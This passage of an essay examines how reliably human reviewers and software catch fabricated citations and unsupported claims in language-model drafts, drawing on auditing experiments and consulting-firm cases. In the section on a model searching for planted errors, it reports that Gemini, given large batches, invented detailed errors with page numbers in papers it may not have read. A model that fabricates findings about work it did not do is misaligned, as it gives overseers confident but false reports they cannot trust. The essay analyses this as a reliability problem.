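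Some of the gain may have come from auditors being more willing to say "fraud". By a rough calculation, a shift that raised false alarms from 17 to 28 percent would by itself have raised detection to about 58 percent, but the actual rate was 70 percent. The auditors' notes also suggest that they judged better. Those given the instruction flagged 32 percent of the sentences related to a fraud, compared with 21 percent for the others, and both groups flagged unrelated sentences about equally often. But the cue may work less well elsewhere, because the researchers chose most of the companies so that the executives' voices showed more discomfort in the fraud cases.

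The instruction didn't help students with internship experience, who were right on 47 percent of the fraud companies with the instruction and 50 percent without it, no better than chance. In the experiment by Glover, Prawitt and Wilks, listing a test's weaknesses likewise helped auditors but not students.

A model's draft has no speaker whose voice might reveal guilt, so a prompt for checking it would have to describe a different sign, such as a rule stated confidently without a source. Reviewers will probably be less reluctant to raise a concern, because a false alarm about a citation wastes only a few minutes and involves no accusation. They may still be very reluctant when an objection means reopening a finished memo on the day it is due.

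### How much weight the old experiments can bear

Many of the experiments used students as participants, which can give misleading results. In the deception study, an experimenter who tested only students would have concluded that the instruction was useless. In other cases, testing students may make a problem look larger than it is, as Hayes suspects it does with over-reliance.

Small groups are another weakness. If an aid changes judgments by half a standard deviation, an experiment with 20 people in each group will detect it only about a third of the time. The effects that such small experiments do detect are also likely to be overestimated, because only a large difference reaches statistical significance. Swinney's experiment had 29 auditors in total, and the one on expert-system explanations had 20.

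Most participants also worked for a single session, for little or no money, on a task such as picking a baseball player or rating a bond from three ratios. A wrong answer had no effect on a client or a career. Participants had little time to get bored, build trust in an aid or learn its weak points, all of which matter when someone checks memos every week.

The record on replication is mixed. Auditors still worked backwards from the sample size they wanted after the AICPA revised its formula, and several experiments found that seniors and managers notice different errors. The link between confidence and ignoring an aid appeared among students and financial analysts but not in the experiments by Hayes and Briggs. Follow-up experiments usually changed the task or the participants, so a different result may reflect that change rather than a fluke in the first experiment. Doubts about Hunton's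 data also remove some support that once looked solid.

A defender of this research can reply that the argument doesn't depend on any single experiment. If students with a tax worksheet, novices with an insolvency system and physicians with a diagnostic program all accept wrong output, the cause is probably not specific to tax worksheets. The case is stronger when the studies have different weaknesses. The rare-target effect appears with letters on a screen and with real mammograms, among novices and professionals, so neither artificial tasks nor student samples can account for it.

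I accept that reply about the direction of an effect, but agreement is weaker evidence about its size. Caruso and colleagues found that smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, possibly because journals published the striking results and not the others. They also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 results that met their criteria, because those results lacked the necessary data.

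### Four questions to ask of an old finding

1. Did the participants have an answer of their own before they saw the aid's? If so, the finding may overstate how often people will reject a model's draft.
2. Could they check the output against an outside source? If not, the finding fits inferences and omissions better than citations.
3. How often was the material wrong? If errors were common, reviewers of a good model's drafts will probably catch a smaller share.
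4. Has the same pattern appeared among professionals and on more than one task? If not, even its direction is uncertain.

The finding that a single reviewer rarely catches more than half of the planted errors does well on the fourth question, since professionals produced similar results in several experiments. But the planted errors were common and mostly visible within the file. A reviewer will therefore probably catch fewer than half of the unsupported inferences in a good model's draft, but more than half of the fabricated citations if they look up every one.

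## What happens when professionals check language-model work?

The earlier predictions would be fairly simple to test directly. A researcher would give tax advisers a model's memo with a known number of invented citations and missing authorities, let them use a legal database, and record what they found and how long they took. The researcher would warn some advisers that the memo might contain errors and tell others in advance that they would be held accountable for its accuracy.

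None of the experiments described so far measured how well professionals check language-model work. Steyvers and colleagues and Palod and colleagues studied what non-specialists believed before they looked anything up. Clinicians compared medical notes with transcripts to count a model's mistakes, but nobody counted the clinicians' own mistakes. These studies therefore don't show what share of fabrications and omissions a professional catches in ordinary checking, or whether warnings or accountability would raise it.

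A realistic test would also need many people. If each memo contains only one invented citation, each reviewer provides only one result, which is whether they found it. A researcher would need about 95 reviewers per group to have a good chance of distinguishing a group in which 40 percent find the citation from one in which 60 percent do. Many of the older accounting experiments had fewer than 95 people in total.

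The mistakes that large firms have published are further evidence. Most of the documents were marketing or consulting reports, and none was an audit. These cases are a poor substitute for an experiment, but the firms had reason to check the documents, because their reputations were at stake and, in two cases, a government was paying for the work.

### Deloitte in Australia and Canada

In July 2025, Deloitte's review of Australia's automated penalties for welfare recipients came out, produced under a A$440,000 government contract. Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, saw that it cited a book by his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford, a professor of public and constitutional law. He had never heard of the book, and its title was outside her field. According to Fortune (2025), he knew at once that it was "either hallucinated by AI or the world's best kept secret".

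The company GPTZero later ran the review's 141 citations through a citation checker it sells. Shmatko, Esau and Cui list 20 probable fabrications in *Deloitte's Citation Situation & GPTZero's Citation Solution*, although they also give the total as 19. The 20 citations refer to only 13 sources, because seven cite two invented books attributed to Crawford and three cite the same invented speech. The speech is attributed to "Justice Natalie Cujes Perry", a name that combines those of a judge and an academic. The government department itself found more than 50 suspect citations, presumably by a looser standard.

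Someone who knew Crawford's work could therefore have caught about a third of the false citations from memory, while other readers would have had to look them up. Rudge's discovery fits the evidence that knowledge of a subject helps reviewers, but it also shows that catching errors can depend heavily on who happens to read a document.

Deloitte refunded A$98,000 and published a corrected version, in which it disclosed that it had used a generative AI system. Deloitte never confirmed that the system had produced the false citations, and it said the corrections "in no way impact or affect the substantive content".

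In a similar Canadian case, Newfoundland and Labrador paid nearly C$1.6 million for a 526-page Deloitte report on its shortage of doctors and nurses. The Independent, a local news outlet, found that the report cited papers that don't exist, at least four according to Raconteur. One citation listed Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing professor, as an author with six other people, only three of whom she had worked with.

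*Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) quotes Deloitte Canada's reply that AI did not write the report but was "selectively used to support a small number of research citations". The firm stood by its recommendations.

Neither reply describes how anyone checked the citations. If a firm can remove a source without changing its findings, the findings either had other support or never depended on that source. The Canadian statement may mean that someone wrote the claims first and then asked a model for sources, much as auditors have worked backwards from a sample size. In that case, replacing a false citation with a real one isn't enough, because nobody has shown that the claim is true. The Independent found that the report had used made-up papers to draw conclusions about cost-effectiveness, so the problem may affect those conclusions as well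 as the citations.

### EY, KPMG, PwC and Accenture

GPTZero found the faults in all four cases that became public in 2026. It had set up an automatic search of consulting firms' public reports and chose to release its investigations of the firms one at a time.

EY Canada published a 44-page report on fraud in loyalty schemes, credited to two partners and a senior manager. GPTZero found that 16 of the report's 27 citations were to sources that didn't exist, and that another four might not exist online. It also reported in *Chasing the Hallucinations* that almost all the web addresses were broken or fake. A reviewer with no knowledge of fraud could have discovered this by clicking on a few links.

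She could also have found a mistake by reading the report closely. Its summary put the world market for loyalty points at $200 billion and said 30 to 50 percent of points went unused. Page 10 put the unused points alone at $200 billion, which would make the total at least $400 billion. The report cited a nonexistent source for each figure. A blog post had cited one of these, a supposed McKinsey report, six months earlier, so EY's authors or their software may have copied that citation.

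EY removed the report and said it was reviewing how the report came to be published. It also said the report was not connected to client work. EY may have checked it less strictly for that reason, but Deloitte's two reports were paid client work and had the same kind of error.

KPMG withdrew a report on companies' use of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, after organisations including the bank UBS and Britain's National Health Service said its claims about them were untrue (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). The Financial Times verified the errors, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*.

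Only four citations in PwC Middle East's four reports met GPTZero's strict definition of a fabrication. Unsupported claims were a bigger problem. The PwC instalment of GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* describes a report that promoted a PwC product called Citizen Pulse and named four national governments as users, though none of the cited sources supported this.

Another of the reports put the number of public charging points for electric cars in China at 13 million. The source it cited put the number at 3.58 million, and 13 million appears to be a figure for cars sold. *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a footnote link also carried a ChatGPT tag. The tag shows that somebody got the link from ChatGPT, but not who wrote the text. PwC responded that it takes accuracy seriously and was "updating a limited number of supporting citations",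 according to The Decoder's *PwC has allegedly published AI-generated reports containing false or fabricated sources*.

Accenture and a Spanish university wrote the paper, which is about AI in African farming. Sina's *埃森哲被指发布充斥AI幻觉论文，曾裁员不会用AI员工* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times article, reports 15 citations with errors such as wrong titles or authors' names. Cawley's *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* (2026) makes the more serious charge that as many as 15 citations and case studies were fictitious. Accenture said there was no evidence that AI had caused the errors, then said it would correct the paper.

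The firm knew about the general problem. Two years earlier, its chief responsible AI officer had published a commentary on how to get users to notice a model's mistakes (Chakraborty, 2024, *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*).

| Firm | Citations reported as false or faulty | Who found them | What the firm did or said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte Australia | 19 or 20 of 141 | Christopher Rudge, then others | Corrected the report, refunded part of the fee and said the findings were unaffected |
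| Deloitte Canada | At least 4 | The Independent | Promised corrections and stood by its recommendations |
| EY Canada | 16 of 27 | GPTZero | Removed the report and began a review |
| KPMG | 28 of 45 altered, 12 more too vague to judge | GPTZero | Withdrew the report |
| PwC Middle East | 4 across four reports | GPTZero | Said it was updating some citations |
| Accenture | 15 | GPTZero | Denied evidence of AI errors, then promised a correction |

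The counts aren't comparable because most of KPMG's altered citations led to a real source under a wrong title, while many of EY's led to no source. GPTZero also has a commercial interest in finding errors, though newspapers have verified some of its results and it publishes lists that anyone can check.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

KPMG's report is especially useful because GPTZero checked separately whether each of the 45 citations matched a real source and whether that source supported KPMG's claim. The KPMG instalment of GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* gives a verdict for each citation. Excluding the 12 citations that were too vague to match, the verdicts combine as follows.

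| Citation | Source supports the claim | Supports part of it | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Altered (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 |

Only one of the five accurate citations led to a source that fully supported the claim, compared with 11 of the 28 altered ones. The sample is small, GPTZero made the judgments itself, and one of the accurate citations may only have been misplaced. Still, the results show that checking whether a source exists is different from checking whether it supports the text.

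For example, the article that KPMG cited about UBS was real, but it didn't describe AI agents doing what KPMG claimed. In another case, the source mentioned "agents", but they were people. A reviewer who checked only that these sources existed would have approved both claims.

The PwC reports suggest that a document can have few invented citations and still contain many unsupported claims. The difference between the two is close to the old distinction between mechanical and conceptual errors. If models get better at citing real sources, a larger share of the remaining errors may be conceptual.

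### Why these cases can't give a failure rate

These cases show that review can fail or be skipped, even at firms whose business depends on checking other people's figures. We can't tell from them how often review fails, because when a reviewer catches an invented citation, the firm deletes it and the public never hears about it.

Development Corporate reports that by May 2026 GPTZero had analysed more than 3,000 consulting documents and found significant problems in six, or about 0.2 percent. This rate does not show how well reviewers catch problems, because the number of drafts that had them before review is unknown. If 12 of the 3,000 drafts did, reviewers caught half of them, but if 600 did, they caught 99 percent.

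The six may also be an undercount, since GPTZero was still publishing its results. The search covered only public documents. Outsiders can't scan a firm's tax memos or audit workpapers. Review of those may be stricter because someone has to sign for the work, or looser because no outsider will read it.

The cases provide even less evidence about omissions. Almost all the errors in them are false statements or citations, which a citation checker looks for and a person named in a report would notice. UBS could object to an untrue claim about itself, but a bank that KPMG should have discussed and didn't would have had no reason to complain. So the shortage of public scandals about omissions is no evidence against the prediction that reviewers miss more of them.

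### Fabricated references in research papers

Academic publishing has larger numbers, although unpaid reviewers do much of the checking there, and their main job is to judge the research. According to Raconteur's summary, a study in The Lancet found that about one in 176 biomedical papers contained fabricated references by early 2026, twelve times the rate in 2023.

Raconteur also reports a study finding that 2 percent of citations in papers on the Social Science Research Network (SSRN), where researchers post their work, were fabricated. This figure isn't directly comparable to the biomedical one, which counts papers rather than citations. If each affected biomedical paper had 4 false references out of 40 (hypothetical numbers), about 0.06 percent of all biomedical citations would be false, and the SSRN rate would be about 35 times higher.

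The journals' reviewers may account for some of the difference, since SSRN posts papers without peer review. But the fields, the authors and probably the methods of detection differ too, so the comparison can't separate the effect of good reviewing from that of careful writing.

*The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, by Naddaf and Quill, describes a Nature analysis suggesting that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 might include invalid references generated by AI. It opens with Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who received an automatic notification that a dental journal had cited him but didn't recognise the reference. Like Rudge and Tomblin Murphy, he could spot the problem because he knew what the cited person had written. Few reviewers know this for more than a handful of the people cited in a document.

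The closest thing to a test of review by several people comes from NeurIPS, a leading conference on AI research. GPTZero analysed more than 4,000 papers that the conference had accepted in 2025 and found hundreds of fabricated citations in at least 53 of them, according to Fortune (2026). At least three reviewers had read each paper, and the conference had told reviewers to flag hallucinations.

So these citations got through despite a general instruction and three readers. That fits the doubts about general warnings and about adding reviewers who all assume the references are fine. The instruction may still have helped, because reviewers may have caught false citations in papers that the conference then rejected or the authors corrected, and there was no comparison group without the instruction. About 1.3 percent of the accepted papers had a detected fabrication, but as with the consulting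 reports, the number before review is unknown.

### A model searching for planted errors

If people won't open every source, a firm might ask a second model to check the first one's work. *When Auditors Fabricate* (Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a model finds errors that researchers planted, much as the workpaper experiments tested people.

Researchers altered 150 published papers on supply chains and medicine, adding three errors to each. One was a spelling mistake. Another reversed the meaning of a claim, for example by changing "robust" to "fragile". The third was an absurd phrase, such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain". They then asked Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the errors in 60 of the papers.

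| How the model received the papers | Errors planted | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time (2 papers) | 6 | 3 (50%) |
| A batch of 7 and a batch of 3 | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| Six batches of 8 | 144 | 4 (2.8%) |

In the last condition the model also reported errors that weren't there. It gave page numbers and reasons for a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster", although neither phrase appeared in any of the papers. These invented errors were so similar to the planted absurdities that a reader with only the reports couldn't have told which were real.

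Parekh and colleagues attribute the collapse to the larger workload. But batch size can't explain much of it, because the model found 15 of 21 errors in a batch of seven papers, and one extra paper is unlikely to cut the success rate from 71 percent to 3 percent. The total of 48 papers might matter if the earlier batches were still in the model's context. A simpler possible explanation is that the model failed to open the papers and made up its findings, since the researchers supplied web addresses rather than the text. Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate these explanations.

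Either way, a firm would have received a confident report on documents that the model may never have read. A human reviewer can also sign off on a file without reading it, but she would rarely invent detailed faults.

The results for the smaller batches are more relevant to ordinary use. Across the first two conditions, the model found 9 of 12 absurd phrases but only 6 of 12 reversed claims. With 12 errors of each kind, the difference could easily be due to chance. Reversed claims are the more dangerous error in a tax memo because "the court allowed the deduction" reads just as well as "the court disallowed the deduction".

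This was a single run of the free version of one model, which is no longer Google's newest, so it is a poor guide to what the best models can do now. Parekh and colleagues also cite two 2025 studies. In Lovering and colleagues' study, the best model found 64 percent of the inconsistencies that experts had inserted into long technical documents. In Son and colleagues' study, no model found more than 21.1 percent of the serious errors in 83 published papers that had needed a correction or retraction. Newer models may well do much better on all three tests. The comparison with human reviewers, who rarely find more than half of seeded errors, is also rough because the errors and documents were so different.

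Some of the models' apparent false alarms may have been correct. Lovering and colleagues found that most of the unplanted problems their models flagged were real errors by the original authors. A firm that dismissed every flagged problem outside its answer key would miss such errors.

### Software and human readers

Software is better suited to checking whether a citation exists than to looking for errors in general, because it can look the citation up in a database. Parekh and colleagues point out that a similar check would have exposed their model's fabrications. It is easy to test a claim that a phrase appears in a document by searching for the phrase. A firm could check quotations from court decisions the same way.

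Such software has clearly done better at catching invented citations than readers who don't look them up. It found false references that three reviewers per paper had missed at NeurIPS, and others that EY's three named authors had published. But these weren't fair comparisons, because many of those reviewers and authors probably never tried to open the sources.

A better comparison is with someone who checks every citation, and GPTZero had an expert label the Deloitte citations by hand. The expert agreed with the software on the 20 probable fabrications but also flagged four garbled citations that the software had passed, though a real source arguably existed for each. On this one document, the software's main advantage over the expert was saving time.

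GPTZero says its own checker misses fewer than one in a hundred fabricated citations, but a buyer would also need to know how often it flags genuine ones. If 5 of 1,000 citations are invented and the checker catches all 5 but wrongly flags 3 percent of the genuine ones, it will produce about 35 warnings, about 30 of them false. That is still a great help, because someone can open 35 sources in an afternoon.

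It might also help with the problem of rare errors. Only one citation in 200 is false in this example, but one warning in seven is right, so the person checking the warnings has more reason to stay alert. She will probably be less careful, though, with the 965 citations the software passed, including any that are real but don't support the memo.

A clean result could also make her more lenient about a weak argument the software never examined, much as the disclosure checklist affected the Dutch auditors, though none of these studies tested that.

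### What the audit rules require

Audit rules did not cover most of the public failures, because a marketing report has no workpapers and needs no audit opinion. When an auditor uses a language model on an audit, the PCAOB's ordinary standards for review and documentation apply, and they require no less diligence than for other work.

This treats the model much like a junior member of staff. It is a sensible minimum and prevents a firm from arguing that the software was responsible. But the same care may not be enough if a reviewer's habits come from checking people's work. She may trust that a junior who cites a contract has at least opened it. With a model's draft, she has to check that the contract exists, that it supports the statement and that the draft hasn't left out a clause that changes the answer.

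The documentation rule may matter more. *AS 1215* requires workpapers that an experienced auditor with no connection to the job could follow. A note that someone "reviewed the AI output" would hardly meet that standard. A record of which sources the reviewer opened, what she compared with them and where she looked for contrary evidence would meet it. It would also let researchers count the errors that review catches before anyone outside the firm can see them, which they currently can't do.
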